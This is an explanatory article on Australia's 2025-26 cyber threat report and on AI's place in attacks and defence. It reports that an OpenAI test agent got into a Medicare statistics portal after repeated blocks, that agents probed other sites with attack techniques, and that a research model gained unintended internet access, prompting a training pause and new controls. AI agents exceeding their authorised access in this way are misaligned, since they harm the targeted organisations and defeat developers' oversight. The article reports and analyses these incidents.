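# Australia's October 2026 warning about AI and cyberattacks

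## The agency, its annual report and its earlier warnings about AI

On 27 October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, released its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*. In the foreword, Richard Marles, the defence minister and deputy prime minister, called artificial intelligence (AI) "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape over the past year". Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) quoted this line the same morning. Other outlets put AI in the headline, including The Straits Times with *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

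### ASD and the ACSC

ASD sits in the defence portfolio, and its Director-General, Abigail Bradshaw, answers to the defence minister. In the *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), she described its work as foreign signals intelligence, cyber security and offensive cyber operations, as the government directs. Signals intelligence means intercepting and reading other people's electronic communications. Offensive operations disrupt or disable an adversary's systems. ASD therefore both monitors foreign hackers and advises Australian companies on how to keep them out.

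In February 2025, the government imposed sanctions on ZServers, a Russian company that rented servers to criminals and had hosted personal data stolen from Australians. According to Marles's foreword to ASD's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–2025* (2025), an earlier ASD attack on the criminals' infrastructure made the sanctions possible.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) is the part of ASD that the public deals with. Stephanie Crowe now runs it, as Bradshaw once did. It staffs a 24-hour hotline, publishes alerts and technical advice, runs exercises and helps organisations that hackers have attacked. It does not regulate anyone. A November 2024 law also stops regulators from using information that an organisation volunteers to the ACSC about an incident, because companies that fear a fine tend to withhold it.

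ASD both intercepts communications and advises the public, which limits how far outsiders can check its warnings. The agency can know things about attackers that no private security firm knows, but it cannot publish most of them. Some of that knowledge reaches the organisations at risk. Martin (2026), in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, reported that more than half of ASD's individual warnings in 2025–26 drew on secret material that officials had cleared for disclosure. In the *ASD Corporate Plan 2025-26*, Bradshaw committed the agency to being transparent and accountable to the public as well as the government. But when an ASD publication says what attackers are doing without giving evidence, readers usually cannot tell whether the claim rests on classified evidence or a general impression.

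### The annual report

The October document is the seventh in a yearly series. Australian Signals Directorate (2024) announced the fifth, for 2023–24, on 20 November 2024, and ASD released the sixth on 14 October 2025. Each covers an Australian financial year, which runs from 1 July to 30 June. The agency's counts in the seventh report therefore stop at 30 June 2026, almost four months before it came out, but Marles wrote his foreword in October and mentioned threats that had emerged "in recent weeks".

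ASD compiles the report with help from other government bodies. For the 2024–25 edition it credited the federal police, the domestic security service ASIO, the Defence Intelligence Organisation, the foreign affairs and home affairs departments, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Institute of Criminology, the privacy regulator and the consumer regulator's anti-scam centre. The report is meant for readers ranging from households to operators of power grids, so advice on choosing a password can appear a few pages from an account of Chinese espionage. The minister signs the foreword, and the agency is responsible for the text of the chapters.

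### What ASD counts

Three totals recur in every edition, and they measure different things.

A *cybercrime report* comes from a victim. Suppose a thief breaks into a supplier's email account and changes the bank details on an invoice, so a café owner in Brisbane pays the thief instead of the supplier. She reports it through ReportCyber, the national reporting website, which passes her report to the state police. Her report adds one to the year's total. ASD assessed in the 2024–25 edition that "the vast majority of cybercrime continues to go unreported".

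A *cyber security incident* is an event that harmed or threatened a system and that the ACSC recorded and responded to. ASD's *2023–24 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2024) describes an incident at an energy supplier in New South Wales. Early in 2024, somebody flooded a firewall at the edge of the company's control network with thousands of login attempts. Every attempt failed because logging in required more than a password, but the overloaded firewall dropped all its connections, including legitimate ones. The company lost remote contact with two sites and restored it within eight hours. Staff could still run the plant on site, and customers kept their power. Incidents can also be less serious. The ACSC takes reports of suspicious scanning, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) and failed attempts, and nearly half of the incidents in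 2024–25 were low-level attacks that failed.

A *notification* goes the other way, from ASD to an organisation that may be in trouble and may not know it. In mid-2024 ASD learned that login details from a utility company had probably leaked, and told the company. Investigators found that an employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a work computer, which copied the work passwords to that account. The employee's own device had then picked up an information stealer, malicious software that collects saved passwords and sends them to criminals. The company found no sign that anyone had used the work passwords. ASD also notifies organisations in bulk. Martin cites an alert in May 2026 to 340 organisations about flaws in cPanel, a program for managing websites, which led to more than 60 confirmed incidents.

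As the cPanel alert shows, one episode can raise two of the totals at once. ASD cautions that cybercrime reports and incidents are separate datasets, that not every crime becomes an incident, and that neither dataset reflects every threat in the country. All three totals also depend on the actions of people other than attackers. Notifications rise when ASD sends more warnings. Reports rise when victims become more willing to come forward or when the law requires them to. On 30 May 2025 the government began requiring larger businesses and critical infrastructure operators to report ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. The first full year under that rule was 2025–26. The kinds of incident that ASD invites organisations to report, such as denial of service, data theft and malicious code, describe what happened to the victim, and there is no category for attacks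 in which the attacker used AI.

ASD grades each incident from Category 1 (C1), the most severe, to Category 6 (C6). The grade depends on how bad the effect was and how much the victim matters to the country, and ASD reads it off a grid. The 2024–25 version looks like this:

| Effect | Members of the public | Small organisations, sole traders | Medium-sized organisations, schools, local government | State government, universities, large organisations, supply chains | Federal government, regulated critical infrastructure | National security, systems of national significance |
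| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sustained disruption of essential systems | C6 | C5 | C4 | C3 | C1 | C1 |
| Extensive compromise | C6 | C5 | C4 | C3 | C2 | C1 |
| Isolated compromise | C6 | C5 | C5 | C3 | C3 | C2 |
| Coordinated low-level attack | C6 | C6 | C5 | C4 | C3 | C3 |
| Low-level attack | C6 | C6 | C5 | C4 | C4 | C3 |
| Unsuccessful low-level attack | C6 | C6 | C6 | C6 | C6 | C6 |

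An extensive compromise of a sole trader is a C5, and a similar compromise of a federal department is a C2. The grade doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or tools. If an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction) made a low-level attempt on a federal department and failed, the incident would be a C6, the same grade as a phishing email to the department that nobody opened.

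### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Much of the argument about AI and hacking concerns flaws in software. In an imaginary example, a manufacturer sells a box that lets office staff connect to their network from home. One of the manufacturer's programmers forgot to limit the length of usernames on the login page, so a long enough username with the right characters makes the box run any command hidden in it. This kind of flaw is called a *vulnerability*, and it may go unnoticed for years.

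In March a security researcher notices the flaw and tells the manufacturer privately. The manufacturer writes a *patch*, a software update that checks the length of the name, and releases it on 9 April with a public notice telling customers to update. Attackers can read the notice too, and compare the old software with the new to work out what was wrong. One of them writes an *exploit*, a short program that sends the overlong name and takes control of the box. Using it is called *exploiting* the vulnerability. The first known attack comes on 12 April, so the *time to exploit* is three days. A hospital that installed the patch on 10 April is safe, but one that installs updates only on the last Sunday of the month is still vulnerable. If an attacker had found the flaw before the researcher did, neither hospital would have had a patch to install, and the flaw would have been a *zero-day* vulnerability.

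AI could in principle speed up nearly every step of this process. A model could discover the missing check, compare the two versions and write the exploit in an hour, or try the exploit on every such device on the internet. It could also find the flaw for the manufacturer and draft the patch. It cannot easily make the second hospital install the update sooner, because that depends on staff, testing and whether the machines can go offline.

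Real cases in ASD's reports follow the same course without any mention of AI. Late in 2024 a maker of network equipment told ASD about a critical vulnerability that attackers had begun to exploit abroad. ASD identified hundreds of Australian users of the device and warned them. One, a major infrastructure provider, patched its system and then saw attackers try and fail to get in, all within 48 hours. The only C2 incident of 2023–24 came through a known vulnerability that nobody had patched in an old test server. Attackers were exploiting vulnerabilities quickly in earlier years too, so speed alone is not evidence that an attacker used AI. In July 2024 ASD and its allies published an advisory on APT40, a hacking group that they believe works for China's Ministry of State Security. The group often exploited vulnerabilities "within hours or days" of someone publishing a proof of concept, a demonstration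 that an attack works.

### What ASD wrote about AI before October 2026

The 2023–24 edition discussed AI mostly in its chapter on cybercrime. Neither Marles's foreword nor the chapter on state-sponsored hackers mentioned it. ASD's concern was social engineering, the manipulation of people into handing over passwords or money. AI would let criminals write spear-phishing emails (phishing aimed at one person) faster and in greater numbers, and might let them imitate a voice from a recording. AI also reduced the skill a criminal needed.

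ASD illustrated this with a hypothetical criminal, Eve, and her target, Alice. Eve asks an AI model to gather public information about Alice and her workplace, then has it write an email that uses the results. Alice follows a link in the email, which installs a program that records her keystrokes. When she next logs in to her work account, Eve gets her username and password. Eve uses AI only for the research and the email. The rest is ordinary crime that exploits Alice's trust.

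The real case alongside it came from media reports, and ASD had not investigated it. An employee of a multinational company received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer, and suspected a scam. A video conference with several familiar colleagues reassured the employee, who then transferred millions of dollars. All the colleagues on the call were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations. The case shows that such a fraud had happened once, somewhere in the world, but not how often Australians encountered one. ASD was fairly careful on this point, and much of the passage is about what criminals "may" do. It added that AI could help defenders sort through incidents and spot malicious emails.

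The 2024–25 edition, published in October 2025, was firmer. ASD wrote in its executive summary that the prevalence of AI "almost certainly" let malicious actors of every kind, spies as well as thieves, work faster and on a larger scale. ASD did not say how many attacks had involved AI, and none of its case studies centred on it.

Most of the uses it went on to describe were familiar. Criminals used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and sound, to make fake voices, videos, websites and identity records. It added two uses that went beyond deceiving people. Criminals were using AI to search stolen data for passwords or blackmail material. AI was also making it easier to run denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, because software could manage a large network of hijacked devices on its own and alter its code to avoid detection. ASD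 responded to more than 200 denial-of-service incidents that year, over 280% more than the year before, but it did not work out how much of the rise was due to AI. It also named a growing supply of hijackable devices as a cause.

In the same edition's section on vulnerabilities, ASD reported that the number of publicly known vulnerabilities had grown by 28% in a year, and it focused on routers, firewalls and old equipment. The section does not mention AI or its use in finding vulnerabilities.

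Nor was AI among the four priorities that ASD set for organisations when it released that edition:

- Keep good logs, meaning records of what happens on a network. Skilled intruders often use a system's own administrative tools, so there may be no malicious software to catch, and only the logs show that something is odd.
- Replace legacy technology, which its makers no longer support. If the imaginary login flaw were in a box of that sort, no patch would ever come.
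- Manage third-party risk, since attackers can get in through a supplier.
- Prepare for post-quantum cryptography, new encryption that should withstand a future quantum computer able to break the methods now in use.

In the executive summary, the agency advised businesses to take "a safe and secure approach" when adding AI to their own systems.

Eight months later the tone was very different. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) published a joint statement. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence under a long-standing arrangement. Six officials signed it:

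- Stephanie Crowe, head of the ACSC
- Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security
- Catriona Robinson, head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre
- Richard Horne, chief executive of the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre
- David Imbordino, director of cyber security at the US National Security Agency
- Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency

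The signatories' central claim was that frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, would exceed what the industry was prepared for and transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They said AI was already lowering the barrier for attackers and shortening the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its exploitation. They also warned that adversaries were already using AI, and that breaches would occur and organisations should plan for them.

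The signatories addressed company boards and executives more than technicians. They said leaders should understand their risk, put basic protections first, give their security staff authority and money, and keep paying attention as the threat changed. They also recommended five practical steps: cutting unnecessary access and external connections, patching faster, dealing with unsupported systems, tightening control over who can log in to what, and rehearsing for a breach. They conceded that these steps were "not new" but argued that AI had made them urgent. They also told organisations to use AI in their own defence, for instance to find vulnerabilities earlier and notice unusual behaviour on a network.

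The June list and ASD's four priorities from the previous October both include unsupported technology, but in the June list patching has moved up to second place, and logging and post-quantum cryptography no longer appear. These changes are consistent with concern about how quickly attackers can exploit a known flaw. They are weak evidence by themselves, because the two documents had different authors and purposes, and patching had long been among the eight basic measures that ASD recommends to everyone.

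The statement has no figures, cases or named model. This is normal for an open letter to executives, but the claim about months therefore rests on the authority of the six signatories. The statement is also less explicit about AI's ability to find flaws than a reader might expect. The signatories wrote of a shorter gap between discovery and exploitation, and of unknown vulnerabilities that would "emerge" as AI systems evolve, which could mean flaws that AI discovers or flaws in the AI systems themselves. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre was the most explicit when it introduced the statement a day later in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* (2026), referring to frontier AI's "ability to identify and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale".

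The texts show ASD's emphasis shifting gradually from scams towards software flaws. In 2024 it described AI mainly as something that could help criminals deceive people. In 2025 it also mentioned speed and scale, but still did not connect AI to the discovery of vulnerabilities. In June 2026, eight days before the 2025–26 reporting year ended, it signed a warning about the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and an attack. By then an allied agency was also crediting AI with discovering vulnerabilities. Marles did not mention AI in his forewords to the 2023–24 and 2024–25 editions, but in the 2025–26 foreword he wrote that it was helping attackers to find vulnerabilities faster and to exploit them.

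## Incidents involving AI in the months before the report

Between the Five Eyes statement of 22 June and ASD's report of 27 October, several incidents made AI and hacking a political issue in Australia. The incidents differed in how AI was involved. Criminals or spies may use AI in an attack, for example to write phishing emails. An AI agent may enter a system without permission while carrying out a legitimate task it was given. Defenders may also use AI to look for flaws in software so that its makers can fix them.

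ASD's warnings up to June concerned malicious use of AI, but the best-known cases of September and October involved AI systems overstepping or defenders finding flaws. An OpenAI agent overstepped when it got into a Medicare website, as did the research model that led OpenAI to suspend training in September. Defenders' audits found the flaws in the programming language PHP that caused alarm in October. Malicious use received less prominent coverage. Beside its article *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*, iTnews carried a headline about new malware, found by the security research group Talos, that lets commercial AI models direct it.

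### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, a federal agency, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a website where the public can generate reports on the use of Medicare items and on spending on medicines.

In June, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model as an agent, without the safeguards it puts on its public models. Given a task, such an agent uses a tool such as a web browser, reads the result, chooses the next step and repeats the process. Training rewards the model for completing tasks, so when a website refuses a request, the model may treat the refusal as an obstacle and try another way.

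This agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, largely from government emails and text messages. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body, and failed. Then, between about four and five in the morning of Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. (Some accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

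OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or login details, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

Nobody noticed the Medicare incident when it happened. OpenAI found it only after its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a US technology company, which led OpenAI to search the records of past training and evaluation runs, billions of them. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company told nobody in Australia until 2.42 am on 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security problems.

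The email sat in the inbox for almost 36 hours, until the agency's cyber security team made its daily check. Staff began testing OpenAI's claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed a vulnerability the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. By then some government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did.

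The agent had gained access 83 days before OpenAI sent the email, and the company had known about it for about a third of that time. The government's delay was shorter, at nine days, but also awkward, because most of the people who would have to deal with the political consequences did not know about the breach during that time.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the company's slow disclosure, and that three other government systems were possibly affected. Albanese said the government did not believe "at this stage" that the agent had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

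OpenAI first replied that its models "took actions we did not intend", but did not say what the actions were. On 28 September it published a fuller apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation. It called this a new kind of cyber incident.

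### Was it a hack?

Albanese had said that the agent gained unauthorised access to non-public files after getting around repeated blocks on its requests. Within two days, security researchers were questioning that description. Alexander Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined old copies of the portal's code in the Internet Archive and confirmed a reconstruction circulating on social media. The code sent visitors who wanted statistics to an entry point that required no login. The portal had required no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also let guests in automatically.

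Parts of Albanese's account might therefore have ordinary explanations. The internal file names he mentioned may have been visible to any visitor. The files that the agent supposedly wrote to the server may have been charts that the portal produced on request. Martin wrote that if the archived code was a good guide, a task force, a parliamentary inquiry and a possible referral to the federal police might all stem from a badly configured website.

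Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the incident was "a hack in the normal sense of the term". He could not understand why an AI agent reading a website was getting so much attention in the same week as an apparent breach of FBI data, which he considered far more serious.

The archived code is good evidence that a visitor could have reached the portal's data without exploiting anything, but it cannot show what the agent did on the portal. The agent's activity logs might show this, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them. OpenAI declined to add to its statement when Martin asked about the blocks and the files.

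OpenAI's email of 10 September is more informative. Its security team described a vulnerability that let the model make the server do things that the public interface should not have allowed. The model created a test file and then read it back, which is hard to explain as an automatic chart. OpenAI sent the email to the agency concerned two weeks before Albanese spoke, and it had no obvious motive to make its model's behaviour sound worse than it was. Services Australia then confirmed that a vulnerability existed. Most likely, both accounts are partly right, and the agent exploited a real flaw in a website that already let guests in without a password.

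The doubts about how serious the case was have proved more justified. The site was a statistics service, and as far as anyone has established, the agent took no patient records. Readers who saw a headline saying that an AI had "hacked Medicare" could easily think it had reached people's medical histories.

Evidence also suggests that OpenAI's agents behaved similarly elsewhere. On the day of Albanese's speech, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published an analysis of public records from May and June. It found that agents given ordinary searches for data had used real attack techniques to probe the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a digital library at the University of New Mexico and the website Data USA. Transluce linked the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already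 investigating, and that checking them all would take months.

An agent that uses attack techniques while looking up statistics could presumably also use them for someone who wanted to break in. But the Medicare breach is weak evidence that the agent was highly skilled, given the state of the website.

### OpenAI before the parliamentary committee

Albanese's disclosure was an obvious subject for the parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Stan (2026) reported on 28 September, in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, that neither Altman nor Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would appear. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI would instead send Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer.

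Kwon testified in Sydney on 6 October and began with an apology. Before the hearing, Kwon read a statement to reporters and took no questions. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, judged that Kwon was senior enough to show that OpenAI took the matter seriously, but that Altman would have drawn far more coverage.

The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Much of the questioning concerned the delay. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted the affected organisations, but had since learned that it was better to tell them early with partial information. He promised that in future OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately and give them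 regular updates.

By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites in Australia. Kwon said the company knew of no further Australian cases. It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents had acted in ways nobody intended. The company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. It was using AI models on about 7,000 dedicated chips to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

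Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI, the company responsible for the breach, was the only party that noticed it, and did so months later, after another incident prompted it to look. Nobody in the government knew about the breach before September, so ASD's incident total for 2025–26 presumably doesn't include it, even though it happened eleven days before that year ended.

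Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated". He advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, because others might deliberately do what his company's agent had done by accident. When the opposition MP Andrew Hastie asked him for a 60-second pitch on the benefits of AI to Australian parents and workers, he talked about scientific discoveries and climate change. In an August survey by JWS Research, before the breach became public, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity.

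Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified at the same hearing that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its models and found none. He said the company would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had found any. Both companies told the committee that they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

The government had meanwhile commissioned its own rapid review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran with several other bodies, including ASD and Services Australia. The agency that had overlooked the email for a day and a half therefore helped review the response. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted that the government released the 18 recommendations on 10 November without the findings.

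The findings have since become public in PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but described the company as constructive after that. It also criticised the government. Incident-handling procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an event like this one, and officials did not consider its wider implications early because they were unsure how new the case was. The review considered the incident important less for the immediate damage than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. This is fairly close to Ciaran Martin's view of the damage, though not to his view of the attention the incident received.

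Albanese accepted all the recommendations on 10 November and announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The recommendations are more tentative. One is that the government "consider" compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a time limit, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty and set no start date. Officials will also examine options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Laws written for human hackers are difficult to apply when a company's AI agent oversteps without anyone there having ordered it to. Such an offence could make the company liable for not stopping the agent.

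### Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's pause

Information Age reported that misaligned Anthropic agents, meaning agents that act in ways their users did not intend, had also hacked other organisations' websites. The headline of an earlier story in the magazine put the number of companies at three. The PM&C reviewers mentioned disclosures by both OpenAI and Anthropic about comparable incidents outside Australia. "Incidents of this nature were warnings months ago and are a reality now," they wrote. News agencies were probably referring to these cases when they wrote in October about hacking incidents involving the two developers' models. According to these descriptions, the models had overstepped and were not being used by criminals.

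While the Medicare case was becoming public, OpenAI was dealing with another failure of control, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause began three days before Albanese's speech and ended five days before Kwon's testimony. It was OpenAI's second in a little over a month. Axios had reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company was halting some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks.

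OpenAI made several changes before or after it resumed work. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff must also write a safety case, an argument with evidence that a model is safe enough. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before release.

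The ban on live internet access most directly addresses the Medicare problem, because a model that cannot reach the internet during training cannot get into a government website. The ban does not affect customers' agents, which run on released models and need the internet to be useful. In the September episode, a model gained access that its developers had not meant it to have, so the ban's effectiveness depends largely on whether the new barriers hold.

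Marles wrote in his foreword to the October report that new threats had emerged from the unintended actions of AI agents and from model testing. As Martin observed, Marles did not name an incident, but most Australian readers would have understood the reference.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to assemble pages before sending them to visitors. By one estimate, 70% of websites use it. On 21 October, six days before ASD released its report, PHP's maintainers published emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) that security researchers had found the vulnerabilities in audits using OpenAI and Google models. The AFP story in The Straits Times on the day of ASD's report credited only an OpenAI model.

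Like the researcher in the login example, the people who discovered these flaws were defenders. The trouble began when word of the flaws leaked early. The security press came to call them PHP2Shell, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes a widespread fear that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

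The sites' operators imposed those restrictions themselves as a precaution, and hackers had not brought the sites down. The operators' fear had some basis, because so many websites used the same programming language that a great many operators had to install the fixes at once. An attacker who could get a model to turn a leaked description into a working exploit could have used it almost immediately.

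By 26 October attackers had successfully exploited decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable to see who would attack them, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). There were no reports of mass exploitation. The first successful attack therefore came within five days of the release of the fixes, which is quick but no faster than APT40's attacks in earlier years. The attacks on decoys show that somebody had a working exploit and was trying it on machines across the internet, but they don't show how many real websites had been compromised or what tools the attacker used.

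AI's role in finding the flaws is much better established than any role in the attacks. When ASD's report came out the next day, website operators were still installing the fixes, and nobody yet knew whether larger-scale attacks would follow those on the decoys.

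## What the report of 27 October 2026 says about AI

Marles signed the report's foreword, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote the chapters, which include an executive summary, a review of the year, an account of the threats and a chapter on resilience. ASD announced the report the same day in a short notice, *ASD releases seventh annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*. Marles and Bradshaw also commented to the press. Marles used the boldest wording about AI, though the most important qualification came from ASD.

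News stories are the route by which several of the chapters' statements about AI became widely known. EconoTimes' *Australia Says AI Could Shorten the Time Needed to Exploit Cyber Flaws* (2026) paraphrased ASD's account of what AI does for attackers. The Queenslander's *‘Take action’: alert as cyber outages set to intensify* (2026), a story from the news agency AAP, carried Bradshaw's comments. The main claims and their authors are:

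| Claim about AI | Author | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It was "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape over the past year" | Marles | Foreword |
| It let attackers find vulnerabilities faster and exploit them at "unprecedented scale, speed and sophistication" | Marles | Foreword |
| New threats had come "in recent weeks" from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" | Marles | Foreword |
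| It was helping criminals and state-sponsored hackers attack at "greater scale than ever before" | ASD | Report, quoted in The Straits Times |
| Defenders once had months to patch, but "now they have days, sometimes only hours" | ASD | Report, quoted by Martin |
| It has "not introduced new cyber threats" | ASD | Report, quoted by Martin |
| It reduces the skill and work that some attacks need | ASD | Report, paraphrased by EconoTimes |
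| It will probably leave defenders less time over the coming year | ASD | Report, paraphrased by EconoTimes |
| It makes attacks, scams and phishing "more efficient, effective and convincing" | ASD | Release notice |
| It lets attackers work "faster, at greater scale, and with greater precision than before" | Bradshaw | Comments in The Queenslander |
| It is "here and it's real" | Marles | Remarks to reporters, in The Straits Times |

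The attribution of "greater scale than ever before" to ASD is slightly uncertain. The AFP story in The Straits Times credits the phrase to ASD, but it also credits Marles's "defining force" sentence to the report without naming him, so the phrase about scale might come from the foreword too. The uncertainty matters little, because ASD wrote of "greater scale, speed and sophistication" in its release notice, which is Marles's phrase with a milder adjective.

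### The minister's foreword

Marles began the foreword by writing that the world's strategic circumstances were the most complex and challenging since the Second World War, and that the rules-based order on which Australia had relied for decades was "in transition". Countries were competing for influence, technology and economic security, and they used cyber operations to pursue their aims "below the threshold of conventional conflict". Stealing a rival's designs or getting into its power network does harm but is unlikely to provoke an armed response. The foreword therefore presents hacking first as a tool of states, and then AI as something that makes that tool more powerful.

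Calling AI the "defining force" of the year ranks it above everything else that affected cyber security, including ransomware, stolen passwords and old equipment. That is a judgement, and it would be hard to confirm or refute with figures. According to The Queenslander, the country's biggest cyber security weakness was legacy technology. Both statements can be true, because the first is about what changed among attackers and the second is about what makes their targets easy to attack. But a reader who saw only the foreword might think that AI was the main reason Australian organisations were getting hacked, which ASD did not say.

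Marles's next claim, about scale, speed and sophistication, is easier to test. Scale should appear in the number of attacks or victims, speed in the time to exploit, and sophistication in what attackers managed to do once they had a target. He wrote of all three as things that had already happened, but gave no figures for them in that sentence. EconoTimes noted that ASD did not count the cases involving AI or attribute the year's rise in incidents to AI.

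The sentence about "recent weeks" differs because it concerns accidents. Marles didn't name an incident, but "model testing" closely fits the Medicare case, since OpenAI was testing the agent when it got into the portal.

That breach was already four months old in October, so if Marles had it in mind, he must have meant by "recent weeks" when such cases came to light. OpenAI's September pause and the October PHP flaws fell outside the year that ASD was reporting on.

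ASD's figures stop at 30 June 2026, which limits how far the report's chapters can support its foreword. Marles wrote the foreword in October, and his "past year" could mean either the financial year or the twelve months before he signed it. The months from July to October were among the most eventful for AI and hacking, and may bear out what he wrote, but this year's statistics don't cover them. The Queenslander reported that the annual update does not cover the PHP flaws or the OpenAI breach, and that the full effect of attacks using frontier models would probably appear in the next edition. If ASD keeps to its usual timetable, that edition will come out in late 2027.

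### What AI does for attackers

ASD's chapters are more specific than the foreword about how AI helps attackers. According to EconoTimes, ASD said AI can gather information, pick out the most likely targets, and help attackers assess weaknesses and combine them into attack paths.

An attack path is a series of weaknesses, each of which helps an attacker reach the next. Suppose a company's receptionist has reused a password that criminals have already stolen elsewhere. That password opens only her email and a shared folder, but someone in the IT department left a file in the folder with the login for a backup server. The server runs old software with a flaw that lets anyone logged in control the whole network. A security team might rate each of the three problems as minor, but an attacker who notices how they connect can take over the company's network. Noticing the connection used to require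 an experienced person with time to spare, but language models can do this kind of painstaking, text-heavy work quickly.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) concluded that AI tools can reduce the expertise and labour that some malicious operations need, and let attackers run them on a larger scale. The first part of this conclusion repeats what ASD wrote about criminals in 2023–24. The emphasis on vulnerabilities is newer, though ASD had reached it before the Five Eyes statement in June. In guidance published in May, ASD (2026) wrote that attackers were building AI models directly into their operations to scout targets, develop tools, go through stolen data and produce material tailored to each victim. It added that this sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities and shortened the time before attackers exploited them. The October report therefore largely repeated, for a wider audience,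 what ASD had been telling specialists since at least May.

ASD says defenders had months to patch in "the past" but now have "days, sometimes only hours". It does not specify when "the past" was, and its July 2024 advisory described a Chinese group that could exploit some flaws within hours. The claim also does not exactly match the report's measurements. EconoTimes reported that the vulnerabilities ASD tracked in 2025–26 were generally exploited within two weeks, and in some cases within two days of a fix or workaround. ASD's wording therefore describes the fastest cases better than the typical one.

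However, defenders have to plan for the fastest attacks, because they don't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit in two days and which in twelve. A warning about the worst case is therefore reasonable advice, even if it is an imprecise summary.

The shortening does not prove that AI caused it, and Martin pointed out that ASD provided no data linking AI directly to faster exploitation. ASD also forecast that wider use of AI would leave defenders less time over the coming year, which implies that much of the effect had yet to arrive. Marles, by contrast, wrote that attackers already had unprecedented speed. Both could be true if AI had begun to speed up attacks and would do so further, but ASD's forecast is more cautious and easier to defend.

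In its release notice, ASD wrote that AI was making scams and phishing more convincing and more efficient. This was its oldest concern about AI and the one most relevant to households, since few of the notice's readers run a network but nearly all have an email account.

### Old threats at a new scale

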